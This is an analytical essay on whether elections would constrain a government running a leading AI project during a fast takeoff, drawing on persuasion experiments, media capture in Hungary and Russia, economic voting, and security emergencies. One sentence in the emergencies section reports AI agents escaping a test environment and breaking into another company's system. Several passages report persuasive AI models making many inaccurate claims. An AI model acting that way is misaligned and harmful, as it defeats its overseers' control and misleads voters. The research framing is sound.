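The government could try to earn credit by announcing what it had prevented. But the announcement would also reveal that its own project had nearly caused a disaster, and opponents could say it was exaggerating. After governments and companies spent heavily to stop computers failing on 1 January 2000, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real. A less honest government could claim to have prevented disasters that were never going to happen. Independent evaluators who could confirm a near miss would help with both unwarranted disbelief and false claims, since voters would no longer have to take the government's word.

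### Experiments on AI persuasion

AI could also change what voters believe by talking to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement. Most then discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for it, and rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 political issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

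In the average version of the experiment, people who talked to the AI ended up 9.4 percentage points closer to its position than people who did not. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

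The AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. However, about 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive versions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because instructing one model to invent facts made it no more convincing.

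Conversations with AI can shift voters' support for a candidate, which they may hold more firmly than an opinion about housing policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before the American presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. Among the 2,306 participants in the American experiment, an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and an AI supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters towards him by about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points among voters who had supported the other side. Lin and colleagues note that these effects are larger than those usually found for video advertisements. About a third of the effect lasted more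 than a month.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could beat people who persuade for a living. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were writing to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included world champion debaters and canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and had time to research them.

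| Persuader | Movement towards the persuader's position, compared with a neutral chat (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters were coached for about eight hours, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching produced no statistically significant improvement. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short, slow replies like a human's, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants mostly could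 not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

In another experiment, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the canvassers raised the average donation by nearly 7 pence, compared with 21 pence for the AI.

After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. A government using this kind of persuasion would gain most from it in the last weeks before a vote, unless repeated conversations sustained the effect. Nobody has tested repeated conversations over months.

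### From experiments to votes

A shift on a rating scale does not necessarily change a vote. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would hold in a real campaign. All these studies also paid their volunteers. Outside a study, few people would choose to spend ten minutes arguing about politics with an AI that supports the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck.

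In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of advertising and personal contact on people's choice of candidate in American general elections is zero. AI might be more persuasive than these methods, but it would be trying to persuade the same voters, who mostly know which party they support and hear from both sides.

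A rough calculation shows how much the effect of AI persuasion on an election depends on the number of voters it reaches. Suppose a campaign persuades 5% of voters to have one conversation with its AI a month before the election, and the AI moves them by 4 points. If a third of the effect lasts until the vote, and each point on the scale is worth a point of vote share, the campaign gains less than 0.1 points. If half of all voters had such a conversation, the gain would be about 0.7 points. That could decide a close race, since the margin in Wisconsin was below one point in each of the last three presidential elections. No party could arrange that many conversations by canvassing, but a government that could adjust the answers of an AI assistant people already used might not have to persuade anyone to start one.

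American campaigns were already using AI heavily before the midterm elections of November 2026, mostly in advertisements. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 worth for the 2024 elections. The project thought its count was almost certainly too low because AI content is hard to detect.

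Some of these advertisements are deepfakes, realistic but fabricated recordings of real people. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes one from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, which shows a fake James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out old social media posts that Talarico did write. A Republican candidate in Georgia went further and had a fake Senator Jon Ossoff mock farmers. Federal law doesn't regulate AI in political messages, and the state laws that do are mostly untested. Republicans seemed to be using deepfakes more than Democrats, though Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, often posted them.

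The security company Check Point also expected AI to make influence campaigns cheaper and more convincing, according to MeriTalk's *Hackers Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections, Report Says* (2026). The company saw no evidence of widespread attacks on voting systems or vote counting. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, warned that the federal cybersecurity agency had cut the help it gives states with election security.

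All this shows how much AI content there is, but not how many votes it has changed. Spending is a particularly poor guide, because campaigns buy a lot of advertising that has little effect. The most important change may be a less visible one, voters' use of AI to learn about elections. In a survey that The Standard cites, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a candidate or race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI summary in a search engine. Only 1% called AI their most credible source. Consultants on both the left and the right now study how to influence the models' answers about candidates.

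### Government control of the media

Governments could influence voters long before AI, and researchers have measured the effect of one method quite precisely. Before Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. About three-quarters of the population could receive it, and a town's access depended largely on where the Soviet Union had put its transmitters. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) used this variation to compare places that could receive NTV with otherwise similar places that could not.

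They found that access to NTV reduced the vote for Unity, the government party, by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. Unity won about 23% of the national vote, so 8.9 points was a very large effect. The party was only a few months old, so voters had little to judge it by except what they saw on television. A state-controlled company took over NTV in 2001.

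A government can gain similar influence without owning the media. *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Adam Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs, 2021) found that Hungary's government placed its advertising disproportionately with outlets whose owners were close to it, and that these outlets reported less on its corruption scandals. Newspapers that depend on a government's money thus have a reason to cover it favorably, even if no official orders them to.

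When Hungary voted in April 2026, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed since 2010. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, describes the country as an "electoral autocracy", in which voters could still change the government but the ruling party had built up advantages through its control of institutions, money and the media. Pro-government outlets made up more than 80% of the traditional media, according to a joint report by Political Capital (2026) and other Hungarian civil society groups.

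International observers monitored television news during the campaign. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) gives the shares of airtime. ODIHR, the election monitoring body of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, issued it with two parliamentary assemblies.

| Channel | Government and Fidesz | TISZA (main opposition party) | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (public) | 65% | 29% | Mostly neutral or positive about Fidesz, mostly negative about TISZA |
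| TV2 (private) | 72% | 26% | Mostly positive or neutral about the government and Fidesz, overwhelmingly negative about TISZA |
| Hír TV (private) | 80% | 18% | Mostly positive or neutral about the government and Fidesz, overwhelmingly negative about TISZA |

Two other private channels, RTL and ATV, were broadly balanced. Political actors also spread AI-generated videos to discredit their opponents, including some that showed frightening consequences of an opposition victory. Fidesz's main message was that war with Ukraine was imminent, a claim Political Capital calls a fabrication.

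Fidesz lost by a wide margin, winning 38.6% of the vote and 52 of the 199 seats to TISZA's 53.2% and 141 seats. Turnout was almost 80%, a record. Orbán conceded, but Political Capital thinks his claims of foreign interference would have given him grounds to dispute a closer result. PACE's *Hungary’s parliamentary elections* (2026), a summary of Hispán's report, says citizens broke through "a captured system".

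The main reason seems to have been that voters could see the country's problems for themselves. Hungary had the highest inflation in the European Union from 2023, and hospitals, schools and transport had got worse. Péter Magyar, TISZA's leader, also travelled the country holding rallies, so he could reach people without television. Online, a new ban on political advertising had removed one of Fidesz's main advantages. Fidesz politicians posted two to three times as much as TISZA's but got half the interactions. AI-generated videos helped Fidesz flood social media, but with few exceptions the posts that did best were light-hearted and personal.

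Fidesz's defeat in Hungary in 2026 is strong evidence that a government with most of the media on its side can lose an election, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen during a takeoff. Fidesz had won the elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022, so voters took a long time to overcome its advantages. They also knew from experience what food cost and how long they had waited for a doctor, whereas voters would have no direct experience of a secret AI project's safety tests. Finally, both sides could use roughly the same commercial AI tools, so the election did not test what happens when the government has much better ones.

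### Exclusive access to stronger models

If both parties have equally persuasive AI and reach the same voters, most of the effect on the result should cancel out, though voters might end up better informed, more confused or bored. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, AI models on both sides moved people towards their own candidates. A government gains a lasting electoral advantage from AI only if the opposition can't match it.

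For persuasion alone, a stronger model may matter less than one would expect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would move opinion by only about 1.6 more points, and one trained with a hundred times as much by about 3.2 more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect. The researchers also had a second model choose the most persuasive of the possible replies from a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. An opposition with only last year's free model could therefore still persuade voters.

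These estimates come from models that persuade mainly by producing facts quickly. A far superhuman system might find something that works better, though there may be a limit to how far anyone can change a stranger's mind. But a government with exclusive access to such a system could also use it to predict how each group of voters would respond to a tax cut and design the cut accordingly, or to search decades of records for an opponent's mistakes. It could find out which journalists were close to a damaging story and publish its own version first. The opposition would be running an ordinary campaign against a government with the equivalent of thousands of brilliant, tireless advisers.

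Giving the opposition the same access, as the committee does in *AI 2027*, might not be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that whoever builds and controls the models can decide which positions they argue for, so power could go to the supplier even if every user has equal access. A government that directs the leading AI project is the supplier. It could give both parties the same campaign tools and still influence how the public version answers a voter who asks whether the president broke the law.

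Such influence would not require lying. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information models have, and so spread inaccuracies unevenly even when the models are told to be truthful. If the government's achievements are public and its failures are classified, even an honest AI will have more information about the achievements.

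Equal access would also require equal computing power. A government with a hundred times as many chips as the opposition could run a hundred times as many copies of the same model. If the opposition used the AI on the government's computers, officials might be able to read its campaign plans. The opposition could avoid this by running its own copy, but every extra copy of the model weights makes theft more likely. An independent body could instead run the system for all parties and keep their records sealed, provided the government couldn't replace its leaders.

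AI could weaken elections as a restraint even if both parties had equal access to it. Voters in the 2026 experiments found inaccurate claims about as persuasive as accurate ones. If that held in a campaign, an AI could make a false accusation against an honest leader as convincing as a true one against a dishonest leader, and could defend both leaders equally well. Suppose this lowered p1 from 0.6 to 0.5, because voters believed some false accusations, and raised p2 from 0.2 to 0.35, because they believed some false denials. The election would then deter only abuses worth up to 1.35, down from 3.6, even though neither party had gained an advantage.

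An opposition therefore needs reliable evidence at least as much as it needs a better campaign tool. If independent evaluators could publish what the project's systems can do and who gives them orders, the opposition could show voters evidence that the government's AI could not easily explain away.

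## Whether AI-driven economic gains would protect the government

Voters who can't judge a secret AI project's safety tests can still tell whether they are better off than before. A takeoff might raise incomes faster than anything in history and might also put millions of people out of work, possibly in the same year. The effect on the government's vote would depend a good deal on what voters had noticed by election day.

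### How growth turns into votes

Political scientists use the term "economic voting" for the habit of rewarding a government in good times and punishing it in bad ones. Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, has relied on it to forecast US presidential elections since 1980, without using any polls. PollyVote's *Fair’s presidential vote equation* gives his current formula. When the president is a Democrat, it puts the Democrats' percentage of the vote for the two main parties at

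48.27 + 0.673G − 0.721P + 0.792Z

Fair defines G as the growth of real output per person in the first three quarters of the election year. P is inflation over the 15 quarters before the election, and Z is the number of those quarters in which output per person grew at an annual rate above 3.2%. The formula also adds 2.25 if the president is running again, subtracts at least 3.76 if the president's party has held office for two terms or more, and adjusts for the elections around the world wars. Under a Republican president, the three economic terms change sign, so growth helps whichever party holds the White House. Fair's last forecast for 2024 gave the Democrats 49.5%, and they received 49.3%, though the equation's typical error is about three points.

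Hibbs (2009), in *The Economy, the War in Iraq and the 2004 Presidential Election*, uses a simpler model called "Bread and Peace". The governing party gets

46.2 + 3.61 × (average growth in real disposable income per person) − 0.307 × (thousands of American military deaths)

The deaths are those in wars such as Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Disposable income is what people have after paying taxes and receiving government payments, so a cheque from the government raises it directly. The output in Fair's equation rises only if people spend the money on newly produced goods or services. In George W. Bush's first term, income grew by an average of 1.72% a year and 1,130 Americans died in Iraq. The model gives him about 52.1% of the vote in 2004, and he won 51.2%.

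Hibbs averages over the whole term but gives each quarter 8.6% less weight than the next. Other researchers think voters forget much faster. *Partisan Biases in Economic Accountability* (Bartels 2007), which builds on Bartels's work with Christopher Achen, finds that each point of income growth in the election year adds 3.6 points to the margin of the president's party, or about 1.8 points to its vote share. Growth in the third year of the term has perhaps half that effect, and growth in the second year has none. Bartels told Vanderbilt University's *Pocketbook Politics and Short Memories* (2012) that the last six months matter most, and that unemployment and total output matter much less than income.

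This disagreement matters if the takeoff is short. Suppose the takeoff raised income growth by ten percentage points for a year. Under Hibbs's model, the government would gain about 13 points of vote share if that was the election year and about 8 if it was the second year of the term. On Bartels's figures, it would gain 18 points in the election year and nothing in the second. Most of the evidence favours Bartels, but it comes from normal times. Achen's model predicts that voters have short memories under "ordinary economic conditions" and longer ones in some others, and people might well remember a year in which their income suddenly rose by a tenth.

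### Putting a takeoff into Fair's equation

In a hypothetical election, a Democratic president is seeking a second term. Inflation has averaged 2%, output per person is growing by 2% in the election year, and three earlier quarters of her term were strong. Fair's equation gives her 48.27 + 2.25 + 1.35 − 1.44 + 2.38, or 52.8% of the vote.

If a takeoff begins that January, the three quarters before the vote would also be strong, and G could take almost any value. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson defined "explosive" growth as more than 30% a year.

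| Growth in the election year | Strong quarters | Share of the vote in Fair's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 52.8% |
| 10% | 6 | 60.6% |
| 30% | 6 | 74.0% |
| 70% | 6 | 100.9% |

The last result is impossible, and 74% is hardly more believable. Nobody has won more than about 65% of the two-party vote since 1916, when Fair's data begin. His equation is a linear fit to fewer than thirty elections, none of which took place when growth was close to 30%. In the fourteen elections that Hibbs studied, average income growth over the term was always between −0.5% and 4.5%. Hibbs also complains that Fair kept changing his variables to fit past elections, which is another reason not to extrapolate far beyond them.

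Growth might also become a worse measure of how well voters are doing. In the elections used to fit these equations, higher output usually came with more jobs and better pay, so G partly reflects both. During a takeoff, output could rise sharply because AI companies were buying chips and selling services to one another, while most households earned no more than before.

Many voters would also stick with their party whatever happened to their income. Economist Writing Every Day's *Midterms* (2026) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman's view that the economy now moves fewer votes, because polarisation has left fewer people willing to switch. Income gains may fail to protect a government in unusual years such as 2020. Pandemic relief payments raised Americans' real disposable income that year even as output collapsed, and the Treasury printed Donald Trump's name on the cheques, but he lost.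 Fair's equation overestimated his vote share by 3.4 points.

### Credit for good luck

A government might benefit from a boom it did little to cause. Justin Wolfers studied this in *Are Voters Rational?* (2002), using elections for US state governors, who do not control the world price of oil. Voters did judge their own state's economy against the national one. But *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?* (Monteiro and Ferraz, 2011) reports his finding that governors of oil-producing states tended to win re-election after the price rose, while governors of declining industrial states tended to lose.

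*Learning about voter rationality* argues that even rational voters should react to events outside a leader's control, because such events give them new chances to learn about her. An oil boom, for example, lets voters learn what a governor does with extra money. A takeoff would let them learn much more about a president, if they could see what she was doing.

Monteiro and Ferraz studied a windfall over a longer period. Brazil pays royalties on offshore oil to the towns that face the wells. Lines drawn from the coast for other reasons determine which towns those are, so mayors could not earn the money or bargain for it. Total payments to towns rose 27-fold in real terms between 1997 and 2008. In the towns that gained most, the budget tripled between 1997 and 2000 and then doubled by 2004.

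The mayors hired many more people, but Monteiro and Ferraz found no significant improvement in schools or health services. In the 2000 election, towns with royalties one standard deviation higher were 16 percentage points more likely to re-elect their mayor. In 2004 and 2008, the money gave mayors no advantage. Monteiro and Ferraz think voters at first didn't know how much their town was receiving, and took the new public jobs as a sign of a capable mayor. Later they learned about the royalties and expected more for them. By 2008, mayors found re-election harder in towns with local media.

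Other work on Brazil supports part of this account. Caselli and Michaels found in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* that reported spending rose more than the services and household incomes it should have paid for. Baragwanath Vogel is less hopeful about the voters. She argues in *The Effect of Oil Windfalls on Political Corruption* that windfalls attract worse candidates and make it harder to tell honest politicians from corrupt ones, so corruption and re-election rise and fall in cycles.

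Even on the more hopeful view, voters needed about four years and a second election to catch up. A government that went through a takeoff shortly before a vote would be like the Brazilian mayors in 2000, who had a great deal of new money and voters who didn't know how much there was. By the time voters were as well informed as Brazilians were in 2004, the government might already have done everything that mattered. Publishing the AI project's revenue and who received it would shorten that delay considerably.

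### Paying voters directly

Uruguay's PANES programme paid poor households a monthly sum for about two and a half years. A cut-off on a poverty score determined which households qualified, so researchers could compare those that just qualified with almost identical ones that just missed out. *Government transfers and political support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) found that recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and that the effect outlasted the payments. The estimate in the paper's first draft was 21 to 28 points.

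A 12-point effect across the whole electorate would be enormous, but an AI dividend probably wouldn't produce one. PANES went to a minority who could see that the new government had chosen to help them. An AI dividend might go to everybody, including people who would never vote for the governing party, and the opposition could promise to keep paying it.

Alaska's oil dividend gives some idea of how voters respond once they are used to regular payments. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, under governors of both parties, and people now regard it as theirs. Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half in 2016. Two years later he abandoned his re-election campaign, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising larger payments. Cutting the dividend hurt Walker more than paying it protected other governors.

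A dividend could still weaken the restraint on a president if it narrowed the gap between her chances of re-election with and without an abuse of power. In the original example, her chances were 0.2 with the abuse and 0.6 without it, and the election deterred abuses worth up to 3.6. She might persuade voters that the money depends on her personal control of the AI systems, which is what they ought to punish. If her chances then rise to 0.5 with the abuse and 0.75 without it, the election deters only abuses worth up to 2.25. Her argument would be much weaker if the law fixed the payments in advance and required any successor to continue them.

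### A government stake in the AI companies

By the summer of 2026, American politicians were already discussing how to share the gains from AI. On 5 June, Trump said that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of making Americans partners in "this revolution". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, had made a similar argument days earlier, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Later that month, Trump presented the idea as a way to make the public rich, according to Hale (2026) in *'It would make 'em rich'*.

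AI-driven economic gains would have to be very large to protect the government. If the government owned a tenth of companies worth $5 trillion in total, its stake would be worth about $1,850 for each of America's roughly 270 million adults. A 4% annual return would pay each of them $74 a year. If a takeoff made the companies ten times as valuable, the dividend would be $740 a year, which people would notice but which would be too little for most of them to live on.

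The stake might influence elections more by giving voters an interest in the companies' success. A candidate who wanted to slow the leading project for safety reasons would have to tell voters that their payments might shrink. The government would face the same conflict, since it would be regulating companies whose profits paid for its most popular programme. Its shares might also give it some control over the leading project. A separate fund with non-voting shares could pay the same dividend without giving the president that control.

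Lichtenberg describes the proposal as partly a response to unease among Trump's supporters. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had spent months attacking AI companies on his programme over lost jobs and the power of a few unelected technologists. This suggests that politicians see AI's economic effects as at least as much a danger to them as an advantage.

### When automation costs the government votes

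Past automation gives governments reason to worry. *Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, found that support for Trump, then the challenger, had grown more in the 2016 US presidential election in areas where workers were more exposed to industrial robots. The paper estimated that if robot use had not increased in the years before the election, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president. This estimate is uncertain because the vote in those states was extremely close and the areas more exposed to robots had other troubles, including competition from imports.

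In a 2021 article, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig reported a similar pattern among individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's risk from automation using the job that someone with the same education, age and background would probably have held before robots were introduced, because automation may already have changed people's current jobs. People at greater risk were more likely to support the radical right. They were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics.

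These voters turned against mainstream parties, which were usually the ones in office. If a populist party were in office instead, they might turn on it, or it might persuade them to blame immigrants, foreign competitors or the AI companies. Robots also spread over decades and mostly affected factory workers. Within months, a takeoff could threaten lawyers, programmers and accountants, who vote more reliably than factory workers and know better how to organise.

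The American economy in late 2026 suggests that an AI boom doesn't automatically make a government popular. Economist Writing Every Day reported just before the November midterms that output was growing at an annual rate of 3.4%, largely because of AI, and that unemployment was 4.2%. Yet consumer sentiment was at a record low. Fair's equation for the House of Representatives, in which growth helped the Republicans, put the Democrats' chance of a majority at 60%, while the betting market Kalshi put it at 91%. Morris (2026) had predicted in February that voters would care more about the accumulated rise in prices than about strong growth and low unemployment.

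AI is only one cause of that mood, since prices, tariffs and a war with Iran also contributed. The AI boom had not won people over, probably because much of it consisted of spending on data centres and rising share prices, and the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of household-owned shares. Unemployment was 4.2%, so AI had not yet caused mass layoffs, but people's fear of losing their jobs may already have reduced support for the government.

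### What reaches voters first

In a takeoff lasting six months or a year, economic effects would arrive at very different speeds. Share prices would react within days. Companies could cut computer-based jobs within weeks of getting a system that did them better, although many would probably stop hiring first. Most people renegotiate their pay about once a year. New factories and houses take longer, and new medicines still have to go through human trials. Without government intervention, investors would probably gain first, workers would then start to fear for their jobs, and most people would be better off only later.

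Official statistics would lag as well. The first estimate of American third-quarter output comes out in late October, days before the vote, and statisticians later revise it. George H. W. Bush lost the 1992 election about twenty months after a recession ended, partly because early figures and news reports made the recovery look weaker than it was. A president who oversaw the first half of a takeoff could likewise lose re-election because of the layoffs, and her successor would benefit from the boom.

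A government can change this order, most quickly with cash. In 2020, the first pandemic relief payments reached Americans about two weeks after Congress passed the law. Layoffs are harder to postpone, but governments have tried to delay bad news until after an election. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Automatic budget cuts due in January 2013 would have meant notices to defence workers just before the November 2012 election. The Obama administration told defence contractors they didn't need to send any, and offered to cover their legal costs if anyone sued.

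The economist William Nordhaus described a systematic version of this behaviour in *The Political Business Cycle* (1975). In his model, voters dislike unemployment and inflation but quickly forget the past, and lower unemployment raises inflation only after a delay. The government therefore tolerates unemployment early in its term to bring inflation down, then stimulates the economy before the vote, with most of the resulting inflation arriving after it has won. Nordhaus compared nine countries and found clear signs of the pattern in Germany, New Zealand and the United States, but few in others, including Britain and Japan.

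Later evidence is also mixed. Bartels recounts how Richard Nixon manipulated the money supply and the timing of pension increases before the 1972 election. But Bartels also shows that incomes grew faster in election years under Republican presidents and more slowly under Democrats, which is hard to explain if every president tries to raise incomes before elections. The economist Bryan Caplan asks in Bet On It's *Political Business Cycles* why governments haven't borrowed vastly more to please voters if voters are as forgetful as Achen and Bartels claim.

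A government that directed the leading AI project might be able to time an economic boom for an election, even if presidents ordinarily can't. It could release a system that cut everyone's medical bills before the vote and delay one that replaced a million office workers until afterwards. It could also send out cheques in September, shortly before a November election. The government in Nordhaus's model chooses between unemployment and inflation, but this one would be choosing when to accept a risk that might be far greater than either. Fixing payment dates and requiring an independent body to approve major releases would remove much of its control over timing.

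### Whether a rich state would still need its citizens

A longer-term worry is that a state living on AI revenue, like one living on oil revenue, would have less reason to please its citizens. A government that taxes wages needs people to work and to tolerate being taxed, which gives them bargaining power. A government that sells oil can instead leave people untaxed, give them handouts and pay for a large police force. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government.

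In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks that advanced AI and robots could make production and military strength independent of population size. He traces the welfare state to the upheaval of industrialisation, when governments feared revolution. If the rich and powerful no longer needed or feared workers, they would have no incentive to pay for public education or a basic income. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and recommends strong competition policy to stop a few companies from gaining so much power.

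Researchers dispute whether oil income makes governments more authoritarian. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing resource income generally did not. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that such income can help democracy, because the rich have less to fear from voters when the government can pay for its spending without taxing them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Monteiro and Ferraz conclude from Brazil that elections, local media and limits on the executive can hold leaders to account even when the government's money doesn't come from taxpayers.

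A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes still needs their votes, as long as it has to obey election results. Carvalho's argument is therefore much stronger if AI also frees the government from depending on soldiers and officials. It would also take time for the government to stop depending on citizens' taxes. Individual income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages, bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. If AI replaced a large share of those wages within a year, the government would lose money before it found a new source, and it would have to ask an elected Congress for the power to tax AI companies or buy into them. That would be a good time to settle who controls the revenue, because the president would still need Congress's approval.

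## How security emergencies affect elections

In an emergency, legislators tend to give the executive what it asks for. On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Senate voted 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1 to let George W. Bush use force against those responsible. Congress would normally argue for a long time over a president's proposal to tax AI companies, but in an emergency the argument would probably be much shorter.

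A fast takeoff could produce an emergency in several ways. AI that finds flaws in software could help criminals or a foreign state shut down banks or hospitals. The leading project's own systems could also cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Giella 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). A rival state might sabotage the project or threaten war to avoid falling permanently behind. A government might also misread or exaggerate one of these dangers.

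### The outages of November 2026

Nine days after the American midterm elections of 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed for about a day. The next day, 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill* reports more than 16,000 cancelled flights. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had failures on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* lists 13 services with reported faults in about a week, nine of them confirmed. Posts online warned of a coming blackout, and fact-checkers found a doctored video of Donald Trump announcing one.

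Officials quickly denied that this was an attack, but they gave different accounts of AI's part in it. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" behind the ground stop, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Two days later the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. But Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he also passed on an industry contact's theory that AI tools rewriting software had overwhelmed older systems. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes an unconvinced Republican senator, who said that if this was all a coincidence, it was the greatest in history.

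The failures may well have coincided by chance. On 1 December, Bedford told a House subcommittee that a contractor's technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had forced through the installation of a router without knowing that the fibre-optic line had a fault. He said this flooded the network with signals (WUWM, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). Microsoft blamed a software bug from July, heavier traffic and missing server capacity. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) found no evidence of hacking. Experts disagreed about whether AI had contributed indirectly by making companies hurry to repair flaws that it can now find. Americans filed more problem reports that week than in any other week of the year, but the previous 30 days had included only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

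The FAA needed nearly three weeks to find a probable cause, which FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes as preliminary. If the ground stop had come ten days before the midterms instead of ten days after, Americans would have voted without an explanation. The Trump administration chose to reassure people. A government that wanted an emergency could have called the failures an attack, and for a while nobody could have proved it wrong. In November the companies had their own records and published accounts of what happened, but if a secret state AI project caused an outage, the government might be the only one that knew the cause.

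### How long a rally lasts

Leaders often become more popular in a crisis, which political scientists call the rally effect. John Mueller's *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970) gave the standard definition of a rally event as one that is international, directly involves the United States and the president, and is specific, dramatic and sharply focused. Presidents were more popular soon after such events, even when they had handled them badly. John F. Kennedy's approval rose to 83% after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

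Famous cases make the effect look more reliable than it is. In *Patriotism or Opinion Leadership?* (2001), William Baker and John Oneal studied 193 military disputes involving the United States between 1933 and 1992 and found that the average change in the president's approval was close to zero. Approval did rise sharply after some disputes, such as those that became full wars. The size of the rise also depended on how prominently newspapers covered the dispute, how the White House presented it and whether the opposition supported the president. A government can influence some of these factors, but the opposition can refuse to support it.

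The table gives approximate figures from Gallup's polls for three of the largest rallies.

| President and event | Approval before | Peak | Months from the peak until the gain had gone | Next presidential election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Carter, hostage-taking in Iran, 1979 | 32% | 58% | 5 | Lost |
| George H. W. Bush, Gulf War, 1991 | 58% | 89% | 8 | Lost |
| George W. Bush, attacks of September 2001 | 51% | 90% | 24 | Won |

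The younger Bush's 90% approval is the highest Gallup has recorded for any president. It was still close to 80% in March 2002, so about three-quarters of the gain remained after six months, and his party gained seats in both houses of Congress that November. A rally of that size would outlast a six-month takeoff, though one like Carter's would almost disappear by the end. In a two-year takeoff, even the largest of the three would fade unless a new emergency renewed it, as the invasion of Iraq did for Bush in March 2003, and a takeoff might bring several such emergencies.

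The rally weakens voters' control only if it lasts until they vote. In the earlier example, the election deterred abuses of up to 3.6, but only up to 1.35 when a foreign threat made almost any incumbent popular. If half of that popularity had worn off by election day, the election would deter abuses of up to about 2.5. A president who knows that rallies fade therefore has less reason to rely on one early in her term than a few weeks before the vote.

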